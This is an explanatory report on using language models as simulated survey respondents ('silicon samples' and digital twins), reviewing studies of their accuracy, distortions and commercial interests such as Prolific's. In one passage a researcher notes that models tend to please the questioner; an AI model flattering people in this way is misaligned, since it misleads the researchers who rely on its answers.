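# Prolific and the debate over replacing human participants with language-model simulations

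## The proposal to simulate participants, and Prolific's response

A silicon sample is a set of survey or experiment answers that a language model produces in place of people. Political scientists proposed the method in 2022, and researchers in psychology, economics and marketing have since taken it up. The survey companies Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics also market synthetic participants, personas or panels (Cummins, 2025, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*). Simulated answers are attractive because they cost very little and arrive at once.

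Prolific, a London company that recruits paid participants online for universities, businesses and AI developers, has a stake in whether simulations can replace human participants. Its staff argue that research and AI development still need answers from real people. The company also supplied the participants whose answers serve as the human benchmark in several of the main tests of simulation.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

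The researcher first chooses a model and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Next, the researcher gives the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. Most personas are short and list demographic details such as age, sex, race, education, income and party. The researcher puts the survey question after the persona, records the reply, discards refusals and other unusable replies, and starts afresh with the next persona. A thousand personas give a thousand simulated respondents, whose answers the researcher tabulates like those of any other sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a variant, the digital twin, in which the prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts.

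The method and its name come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a Brigham Young University paper published in a journal the following year. They wrote their personas in the first person. In one, a young, white, upper-class man who is a strong Republican starts to list four words for people who support the Democratic Party. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, finished the list with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

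It matters where the personas come from. People who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model left to invent its own respondents would invent the wrong mixture of them. Argyle and colleagues therefore copied their personas from real respondents to large surveys, mainly the American National Election Studies, and made one simulated respondent for each real one. If V is a vote and B a persona, the estimate is

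P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all personas B.

The survey supplies P(B), the share of the population that fits each description, so the model is used only for P(V | B), the chance that a person of that description votes a given way. Using the survey's shares corrects the mix of people, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about how a group votes.

In the first of three studies, 2,873 human judges rated four-word lists like the one above, and they attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to humans. The third study was a harder test, because four words give a judge little evidence. For each of eleven survey items, the team had GPT-3 predict a respondent's answer from that person's other answers. They then compared how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and the simulated data. Cummins later calculated that the two sets of associations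 correlated at 0.72. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers of US politics could explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human subjects. They did not think the method could simulate a specific individual.

Doubts followed within a year. In 2023 another group of political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from 7,530 respondents to the same election survey, and asked how warmly each felt, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. The overall averages looked good, with every one within a standard deviation of the human figure. But when the researchers estimated how traits such as age, education and party predict these feelings, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the human and the simulated data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave a different spread of answers in July than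 in April, because the model had changed in between.

ChatGPT's answers also varied too little. This fault, called under-dispersion, appears in much of the later work and can't be seen from averages alone. Suppose ten people rate a cereal from 1 to 5, and two of them choose each number. Their average is 3. A model that answers 3 eight times, 2 once and 4 once has the same average, but its standard deviation is about 0.45, compared with 1.41 for the people. A manufacturer that saw only the simulated ratings would wrongly conclude that nobody loves the cereal, although two of the ten people gave it a 5.

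*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a phonemic fluency task, in which people produce as many words as they can that start with a given letter. Many models had a plausible average count, but they did not cover the human range, either individually or pooled. One likely reason is that a single model simulates every respondent, so all the respondents draw on the same knowledge.

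The way a researcher collects a model's answers can improve how well they match human opinion. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes tests of several methods by Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford. They first looked at the probabilities a model assigned internally to options A, B, C and D, which matched human opinion poorly. The match was closer when they asked the model to simulate 30 people at once or to state the likely distribution of answers. It was closer still when they showed the model how the group had actually answered a related question, but this method requires some human data.

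### How much depends on the maker's choices

Every step of the procedure leaves something to the researcher's judgement. Cummins, of the universities of Bern and Oxford, measured how much four of these decisions matter:

- the model, out of nine
- its temperature (four values) or, for models that reason before answering, its reasoning effort (two values)
- the demographic detail in the persona: none, age and gender only, or a full profile
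- the presentation of the questions: all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a time

Five of the models had a temperature setting and four had an effort setting, which made 28 versions. Combining these with three levels of detail and three ways of asking gave 252 configurations. Each configuration simulated the same 85 real people, who had completed one questionnaire on belief in a just world (the idea that people get what they deserve) and another on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

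Cummins then checked whether each configuration ranked the 85 people correctly, reproduced the spread of their scores, and recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires.

| What Cummins compared | Human benchmark | Silicon configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Order of people, just-world belief (1 is perfect) | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Order of people, gut feelings (1 is perfect) | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
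| Distance from human distribution, just-world belief (0 is perfect) | 0.05 between two halves of the human sample | mean 0.19 |
| Distance from human distribution, gut feelings (0 is perfect) | 0.03 between two halves of the human sample | mean 0.07 |
| Correlation between the questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

Small changes to the configuration had large effects. The configuration that came closest to the human correlation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. The same set-up gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Configurations that ranked people well on just-world belief tended to do worse on the correlation, so a researcher could not simply choose the best one.

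Some of this spread is presumably noise in the human benchmark, because 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins used one half of the human sample to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, barely better than the silicon samples' 0.26. But the configurations that did best on this test had little or no demographic information in their personas, even though the method is supposed to work because of the personas.

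A second study is less exposed to that problem. Cummins reran Argyle and colleagues' third study with 500 of the election-survey respondents and 66 configurations, of which 53 produced enough usable answers. The match with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 in the original. Two careful researchers with the same human data could therefore publish opposite conclusions about whether silicon samples work. The models varied from GPT-3.5 to small versions of GPT-5, and none is a leading model now. Cummins saw no sign that the newer ones did better.

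As a remedy, Cummins proposes tuning the configuration on one part of a human dataset and testing it on the rest. This failed in the small study, where the best configuration missed the correlation by 0.003 in the first half of the data and by 0.381 in the second. It worked in the larger study, with a match of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. Either way, the researcher has to collect human answers first, and Cummins knows of no validation method that avoids this.

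### What a simulation might replace, and for what purpose

Whether simulation works depends on what it replaces. A model standing in for a particular person has to give the answer that person would give, while one standing in for a population only has to match the share of people choosing each option. A model can match those shares exactly while getting every individual's answer wrong, so success with populations is no evidence of success with individuals.

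An experiment, by contrast, aims to estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to the average answer. If simulated respondents rate vaccines ten points too favourably both with and without a persuasive message, the error cancels and the estimated effect of the message can still be correct. A study published in *Nature* in 2026 used GPT-4 to forecast treatment effects in 70 past US experiments, and Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, discussed it when it came out.

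The remaining candidate is human judgement of AI output, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. Developers use these judgements, called preference data, to train and evaluate models. A model that supplies the judgements stands in for the people whose approval the developer wanted to measure.

Miller reported that Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, and colleagues have argued for modest uses of simulation: testing assumptions cheaply, running pilot studies, estimating how many participants a study needs, and combining simulated with human respondents. Anthis concedes that models give less varied answers than people do, stereotype some groups, tend to please the questioner, make errors no human would make, and generalise badly to new settings. Anthis thinks researchers can already reduce the stereotyping and the tendency to please, but that fixing the non-human errors and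 poor generalisation may have to wait for a better theory of how the models work.

The argument for pilots is strong where a human study follows. If a simulation picks the weaker of two question wordings, the researcher loses a little precision, but real respondents still decide the result. Luke Hewitt, also at Stanford, told Miller that trust in the model matters less for such choices. Estimating sample size is riskier, because the calculation depends on how much answers vary, and simulated answers vary too little. The number of people a study needs grows with the square of the ratio between the spread of answers and the size of the effect. In the 2023 test of ChatGPT, the simulated answers implied a spread of 16.1 and an effect of 12.5, compared with 31.4 and 7.8 for the human answers. Based on the simulated figures, 33 people would have been enough to detect a change in hostility between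 the parties, but based on the human figures, the study would have needed nearly ten times as many.

David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, has worked out a mixed design that falls further along the range. For example, a model might estimate 60% support for a policy across 10,000 simulated respondents. The researcher also surveys 200 real people, simulates those same 200, and finds that the model overstates their support by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 52%. The human answers correct the estimate, and the simulated ones narrow its margin of error to the extent that the model's mistakes are consistent. With full substitution, the researcher would not survey the 200 people and so could not detect the eight-point error.

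### Prolific's business and its position

Prolific grew out of a tool that two Oxford doctoral students built to find participants for their own research. It runs an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take studies rather than being drawn at random from the population. Prolific counts more than 200,000 active participants, and its *From strategy to algorithms* puts the company's share of online academic surveys of people at around 40%. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White, the chief operating officer, told Asplund that the company has four groups of customers: academics, the laboratories that build the most advanced AI models, smaller companies with AI products, and businesses doing market research.

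Prolific charges customers a fee on top of what they pay participants. Under the rates in Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, a business that pays participants $70 owes Prolific another $30, and a university that pays the same amount owes $23.33. Customers must pay participants at least $8 an hour. Larger contracts with AI laboratories instead bundle pay, recruitment and quality checks into one price, according to Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated Prolific's annualised revenue at about $350 million in April 2026, including the money passed on to participants.

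Prolific's public position is milder than its commercial interest might suggest. *Synthetic data vs human data* (Banks, 2025), an article on the company's site dated 23 May 2025, recommended synthetic data for early prototypes, a blend for core training and a larger human share for fine-tuning, and called human data "essential" for evaluation. The article mostly discusses synthetic data for training AI systems, such as invented bank transactions or images of tumours, so it is only indirectly relevant to simulated survey respondents. It ends by promoting Prolific's services.

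On 17 November 2025, Prolific published *How Columbia Business School created the most extensive public dataset* (Bhatia, 2025), about a project that had built digital twins of Prolific participants. Prolific concluded there that twins are "not ready to replace real human participants for most research applications." Olivier Toubia, who led the research, advised more narrowly in the same piece that companies should not deploy twins without testing them in their own use case. Prolific's researchers have since run their own comparison with 996 Americans and concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but cannot substitute for measurement (Research Live, *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*).

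Enzo Blindow, the company's vice-president for data and AI, made a similar argument about training data in The AI Report's *Enzo Blindow, Prolific* (2026), an interview of 9 July. He likes synthetic data for prototypes because it is cheap and fast, but thinks only human data can raise quality beyond a certain point.

Prolific loses a fee whenever a customer replaces a participant with a model. Sacra's *Prolific*, a profile of the business, lists substitution by synthetic data among the company's main risks. Prolific's claims may still be true, and Cummins, who doesn't sell access to participants, also thinks silicon samples need human data. But the company's financial interest is a reason to look for the same findings from people with nothing to sell. The same applies to favourable results from companies that sell simulations.

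Prolific could also benefit from simulation. Digital twins are built from real people's answers, Cummins's tuning needs a human benchmark, and Broska's design needs its 200 respondents. Prolific can sell all of these, and the Columbia case study ends with an offer of participants to researchers who want to "benchmark synthetic data against real human responses." White told Asplund that synthetic data may increase demand for human data, and that the platform might one day advise customers whether a study needs real answers, simulated ones or both.

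Prolific could profit from simulation if every new question and every new model has to be checked against fresh human answers, but probably not if one good benchmark lasts for years. Toubia's team has already put its data online, so anyone can test a digital twin against those participants' answers without paying Prolific again.

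## Can a model answer as a particular person would?

The data that Toubia's team put online form the most detailed public dataset for building digital twins.

### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

In January 2025, a Columbia team began surveying Prolific participants matched to the US population on age, sex and ethnicity (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Twin-2K-500*). Of the 2,509 people who finished the first survey, 2,058 finished all four. The four surveys took almost two and a half hours on average and earned each person $37. Columbia Business School funded the study.

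The first three waves contained 500 questions. More than half were about personality, and others covered demographics, reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk. The remaining 88 came from classic behavioural economics experiments and a pricing study in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products. The fourth wave repeated these 88 questions to see how consistently people answer.

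In a first test, the team gave each person's other answers to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it answer the 88 questions as that person. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random answers. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the team reported that the twins had reached 88% of the human benchmark. The twins also reproduced about half of the experimental effects.

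### Why the accuracy scores look high

The Columbia team calculates individual-level accuracy as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between simulated and real answers ÷ range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 0.83.

This score overstates how well a model predicts individuals when most people answer alike. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model answers 4 for everyone. The average gap is 0.4 and the range is 4, so the accuracy is 0.90. But a company could not use these predictions to find its one enthusiastic customer, because they are the same for everyone.

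The correlation between human and simulated answers across people reveals this problem but not others. If two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins both answer 3, each twin is one point off. If the twins instead answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they are now in the right order, so the correlation improves while the accuracy stays the same.

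### Nineteen new studies

The first test used well-known experiments, which may have been in GPT-4.1 mini's training data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same participants back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one study. *Science Advances* published the results in September 2026, and Gupta (2026) covered them that month for *Science News* in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

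Columbia Business School's AI in Business Initiative partly funded the research, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The school also has an interest in digital twins, because its *Digital Twins Lab* offers a platform where researchers can ask 2,000 of them their own questions. A poor result therefore doesn't obviously suit the team, although Prolific has used it.

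The main twins ran on the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, with all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt. Peng and colleagues compared them with the same model given only 14 demographic details, the same model given nothing about the person, and random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
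| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than its accuracy with no information about the person. The gain over demographics is small enough that it could be chance. The human benchmark of 0.817 from the earlier dataset gives only a rough idea of how much room was left for improvement, because it comes from different questions.

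The full profiles did help tell people apart. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and averaged about 0.2, clearly higher than with demographics alone. This is still a weak correlation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence. Squaring it shows that the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

The twins' average answers also differed from the human averages, typically by 0.352 standard deviations. On a seven-point question where human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about half a point. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes the twins' average about as accurate as the average of ten real respondents, however many twins are surveyed.

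The team also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Columbia data. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, so the newer models in the comparison did no better. None of the models tested is a leading model now, so the result doesn't rule out improvement with current ones.

### Five distortions

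Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. The first, insufficient individuation, means that twins stay too close to what the model would say for anyone. Twins' answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person and 0.252 from the person's real answer.

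Stereotyping is the tendency to answer as a typical member of a group. Twins with full profiles were only 0.132 away from twins with demographics alone, which suggests that a person's 500 answers mattered less than their sex, age and party.

These distances are weaker evidence than they look. Two predictions from the same model share its tendencies, and neither contains the randomness of a human answer, so they would probably be close even if both were as accurate as the data allowed. People in the Columbia dataset differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18. The lack of variation and the tiny gain in accuracy over demographics are better evidence that the profiles had little effect on the twins' answers.

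The third distortion, representation bias, is unequal accuracy across groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics or moderate religious attendance. A company that used twins to study its poorer customers would get less accurate answers without any sign of the problem.

Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Correcting for a single political lean would be hard, because the twins were more favourable to both people and technology. However, they rated creative ideas lower when the ideas came from humans.

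The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins know more and reason better than the people they simulate. One classic experiment in the original dataset tests whether an irrelevant number sways people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of the humans gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, so the irrelevant number had no effect on the twins' answers. In another experiment, about 45% of the humans refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. Only 4% of the twins refused it.

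People tend to stay with whichever option someone has preselected for them. The twins did so strongly in a famous version of an experiment on this bias, but not in a new version. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the famous result from its training data. If so, tests that use classic experiments will make twins look more human than they are.

### How predictable were these people?

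A correlation of 0.2 may be low because the model predicts poorly, or because 500 answers about personality and reasoning don't help much in predicting whether somebody will share a news article. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, on the same profiles. Unlike the twins, XGBoost needs some participants' answers to the new question before it can predict everyone else's.

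This comparison is the best result for the twins. XGBoost needed the answers of about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed none, so they offer some information about who will score higher or lower on a question nobody has yet asked. Even with 650 participants' answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the profiles, or from how unpredictable people are, so a better language model might not raise the correlation by much.

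An independent test at Nanjing University had similar results. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used six other models to build twins from the original Columbia dataset. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with the 71.7% that Toubia's team had reported, and most correlations across people were below 0.30. The models differed more on the classic experiments, reproducing between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most effects but wasn't the most accurate at predicting individuals' answers.

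### Twins built from interviews

A Stanford-led team has reported much better results. The 2024 version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues) had a headline figure of 85%. The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and rewritten the paper.

Three members of the team cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth cofounded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Google, Toyota Research Institute, American Express and AXA were among the funders. The survey firm Bovitz, rather than Prolific, recruited the participants.

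In the summer of 2024, 1,052 US adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. They then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and several economic games with real money, and did them all again two weeks later. Park and colleagues gave a language model the interview, the person's survey answers or both, always leaving out the answer it had to predict. For the General Social Survey, they counted how often the simulation chose the same option as the person. The last column below divides each score by the human retest score.

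| Source of the answer | Exact matches | Share of retest score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The old 85% was a ratio of this kind, so it doesn't mean that the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time. A method that gives everyone the same answer already gets 75%. The Columbia figure of 0.748 is a raw score, and it gives credit for near misses as well. Dividing it by 0.817 would give 92%, which looks better than Park's 85% even though the Columbia twins hardly improved on a prompt with no personal information. (The two Columbia scores come from different questions, so this ratio is only an illustration.)

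The 2024 paper's correlations were also much higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across the questions each person answered. If everybody likes holidays and dislikes going to the dentist, a model that predicts this for everyone gets a high correlation across the two questions for each person, but no correlation across people on either question. Zhang and Ma also found much higher correlations within a person than between people in their own data.

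Some of Park's advantage remains after these adjustments. The combined simulations beat always guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, which is possible only if their answers reflect differences between people. They agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, whereas the demographic simulations agreed more with the simulation given no personal information than with the real person. Several of the distortions that Peng and colleagues describe also shrank. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70% of the human spread with demographics to 87% with the combined information.

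The newer model probably explains only a little of this, since the ratio for interviews was already 85% in 2024 and is now 87%. The choice of questions seems to matter more. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten survey items and some basis for inferring another four in ten. The simulations given survey data also had the person's other answers from the same survey. The Columbia twins, by contrast, had to answer questions about unfamiliar material. Peng and colleagues had worried that Park's interviews might overlap with the test. The new version removes 27 survey items that were too close to an interview question, but a simulation can still benefit from interview questions on related topics.

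Results from the economic games support this explanation. In these games, the simulations predicted what people would do with real money, and extra information did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when the prediction for everyone was the sample's average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later. Knowing a person's opinions apparently helps a model predict their other opinions, but not how generous they will be.

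### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

High accuracy alone would not make twins safe to analyse in place of people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a test in which predictions that were 90% accurate still produced a regression estimate that was off by about 30%. This happens when the errors depend on the variable being studied. If twins slightly overstate Democrats' donations and slightly understate Republicans', the errors can cancel in the overall average while the difference between the parties is overstated.

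Broska's mixed design, which adds a human sample, can correct such errors. For a population average, the paper gives its general form:

estimate = H − λ × (S₁ − S₂)

H is the average answer of the human sample, S₁ is the average answer of simulations of those same people, and S₂ is the average answer of a much larger simulated sample. If S₁ shows more support for a policy than S₂, the people in the human sample probably support it more than the population does, so the formula lowers H. An error that affects all simulations equally appears in both S₁ and S₂ and cancels. The weight λ sets how much of the adjustment to apply, from 0, which ignores the simulations, to 1, which applies all of it.

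The method requires that the two groups come from the same population, that nobody has trained the model on the answers in either sample, and that the human sample is large enough to estimate the correction. Its benefits have been small so far. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social surveys.

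The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the Columbia twins would add to a human sample. This is a new calculation, not a published result, and it assumes that a researcher wants a population average, has unlimited twins from the same population as the human sample, and knows the best value of λ. The variance of the estimate is then multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers across people, so n people with twins give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people without them. With r = 0.2, adding twins to a sample of 100 people gives the precision of about 104. Matching the precision of 200 people would require a correlation of about 0.71.

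When the correlation is this weak, a poor choice of λ can make the estimate worse than ignoring the twins. If the twins' answers vary as much as human answers and the researcher sets λ to 1, the estimate from a hundred people is only as precise as one from about 62 people without twins. It is also unrealistic to assume unlimited twins, because each one requires a real person to answer hundreds of questions first.

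The gain would be larger for attitude questions like those Park and colleagues asked. They report a correlation of 0.64 for survey items with ordered answers, using a method that estimates the correlation between the underlying attitudes. The correlation between the answers themselves is presumably lower, but even a correlation of 0.5 would make a hundred people as informative as 133. Since a two-hour interview costs far more than a short survey, this would save money only if researchers could reuse the same interviews for many studies.

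## Can simulated samples match public opinion and experimental results?

A simulated sample can get individuals wrong and still match the population if the errors balance out. Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the result, tested whether they do.

### Prolific's test with 996 Americans

Prolific's researchers surveyed a politically representative online sample of 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, and an AI interviewer collected longer answers. The researchers then tried to reproduce the survey results with simulations. Some simulations had no information about the participants, some had demographic personas, and some had both demographic personas and interview transcripts. Research Live, which quotes the preprint's first author, Andrew Gordon, does not name the models or give the error formula.

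The simplest method was to ask the model once what share of people would choose each answer. Simulating all 996 people from their demographics instead roughly tripled the distributional error, the gap between the simulated and human shares. Gordon attributes this to the personas collapsing onto "stereotyped modal answers", meaning that each one gave the most common answer for its type.

Suppose 50% of people prefer tea, 30% coffee and 20% water. Tea is the most likely answer for almost any persona, so if each persona has to pick one drink, they may all pick tea. The simulated result is then 100/0/0, which has the right drink in first place but misplaces 50 percentage points of the distribution. A direct guess of 40/42/18 misplaces only 12 points, but wrongly puts coffee first. Gordon found a similar pattern in the real data, where the worst method at reproducing the distribution was among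 the best at picking the most popular answer. A company that checks only whether a simulation picks the most popular answer could therefore choose the method that is worst at reproducing the distribution.

Interview transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the simulations still did worse than the single direct request. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer helped more, cutting the error by 35–48%. In the drinks example, half of the personas might give 60/25/15 and the other half 40/35/25. All of them would pick tea if they had to choose, but their probabilities average 50/30/20. This method also keeps a separate record for each persona, which a single request can't provide. But if the reduction applies to the tripled error, the remaining error is still one and a half to two times that of the direct request.

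The team also tried multilevel regression and post-stratification, a standard polling correction that estimates the opinion of each type of person and weights each estimate by that type's share of the population. It did not reduce the remaining error, probably because the mix of personas already roughly matched the population.

None of the methods matched the accuracy of a second human sample. A second sample is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because two surveys of 996 people typically differ by chance by about two percentage points on an evenly split question. But two samples from the same panel share whatever is unusual about its members, so a simulation could match a second sample's accuracy and still misrepresent the public.

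### Asking for the distribution directly

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Harvard researchers Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also found that direct requests worked better than personas. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 20 times as a member of the group. They also asked it directly for the group's distribution of answers.

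The direct request was closer to the human distribution than the simulated individuals were in 77.3% of cases. Its estimate of the average answer was also better, by about a tenth of the response scale. The two methods differed most in the spread of answers. Direct requests overstated the standard deviation by 0.042 on average, while the simulated individuals understated it by 0.423, often because all 20 gave the same answer. This uniformity was an advantage only when the real group was nearly unanimous.

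The survey's results were published before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model may have learned some of them. That would probably help a direct request more than a persona, because a direct request is for the kind of figure that pollsters publish. However, Gong and colleagues think the training data probably did not include results for their particular groups.

They also found that the errors from direct requests were partly predictable. A statistical model that used only the question's wording, the group and the prompt explained 53% of the variation in error on questions it had not been fitted to. The same approach failed for simulated individuals. A pollster could therefore use direct requests where the expected error is small and pay for human answers elsewhere, though fitting the statistical model also requires human answers.

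Researchers can still use personas in ways that a direct request doesn't allow, such as asking follow-up questions or showing a persona a political message to see whether its answer changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, which sells human survey data and so has an interest similar to Prolific's, ran a more elaborate simulation. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 demographic profiles from US Census data and added political attitudes predicted from about 15,000 Verasight respondents. They then asked GPT-5.4 to estimate how likely each persona was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

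The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer option, but it varied a great deal:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal budget trade-offs | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strikes on Venezuela | 12.8 |

Morris and colleagues estimated how much error to expect from a human poll by repeatedly drawing 1,000 respondents from their real data. The simulation's error was nearly as low on voting for Congress and approval of Trump. Clients need simulations least for these questions, because pollsters ask them constantly and party loyalty largely determines the answers. GPT-5.4's error was largest on the question about the strikes on Venezuela, which happened after its training.

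Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not a model's mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse. The personas tended to repeat the national picture in the news summary, which reduced the differences between them.

Errors within parties were larger than the overall error, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Both simulated groups were too close to an even split, so their errors partly cancelled in the national figure. Some of this may come from how Verasight built the personas. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could produce too many Republicans with liberal views.

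Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found the opposite distortion. Its digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, according to Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. They also estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Pew has a position in the debate too, because it considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion (Smith, *How well synthetic samples*).

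A correction that moves the groups closer together would improve Pew's results but make Verasight's worse. Researchers need human answers from those groups to tell which correction to use.

Election results are a benchmark that no survey company controls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with same-day polling averages in 14 US Senate races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polling averages. Fourteen races are too few to make much of a two-point difference, and an average of many polls is harder to beat than a single survey.

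### Do newer models do better?

So far, Verasight's tests show little sign that newer, more capable models simulate public opinion more accurately. Its first study, in 2025, compared five OpenAI models and found GPT-4o-mini the most accurate. Verasight later added o3 and GPT-5, which were newer and generally more capable, but both did worse. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version performed about equally, and combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude left the overall error almost unchanged.

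Changes in method had clearer effects. Having GPT-5.4 reason through each persona's party, ideology and background before answering reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Moving the personas' answers partway towards a direct estimate of the national result also reduced the error, especially on questions about recent events.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with people in the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The personas' opinions were much more tightly linked than people's, which suggests that this fault is widespread among models. For example, a person may support gun control and oppose abortion, but a persona is more likely to hold views that usually go together. A simulation with this fault could match the public on each question separately and still mislead anyone studying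 how opinions combine.

OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so these results do not settle what current ones can do.

### A simulation compared with seven human samples

The most favourable result for a commercial simulation comes from a British study by Michael Muthukrishna, of New York University and the London School of Economics, and Ben Warner, a co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that Electric Twin funded the study and that both authors hold shares in the company. They preregistered the study, and a separate polling firm handled the human fieldwork. Lagonsin does not name the language model used in the simulation.

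The study asked the same questions of 7,755 people from seven sources: Prolific, two other opt-in panels, two services that combine several panels, and two "river" samples, recruited through advertisements or posts on Facebook and Instagram. The questions covered personal finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine. On most questions, Electric Twin's result fell within the range of the seven human results.

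The wider the range, the less impressive this result is. Voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between the human sources. If their estimates of a party's support ran from 25% to 45%, a simulated estimate of 44% would fall within the range even if the true figure was 35%.

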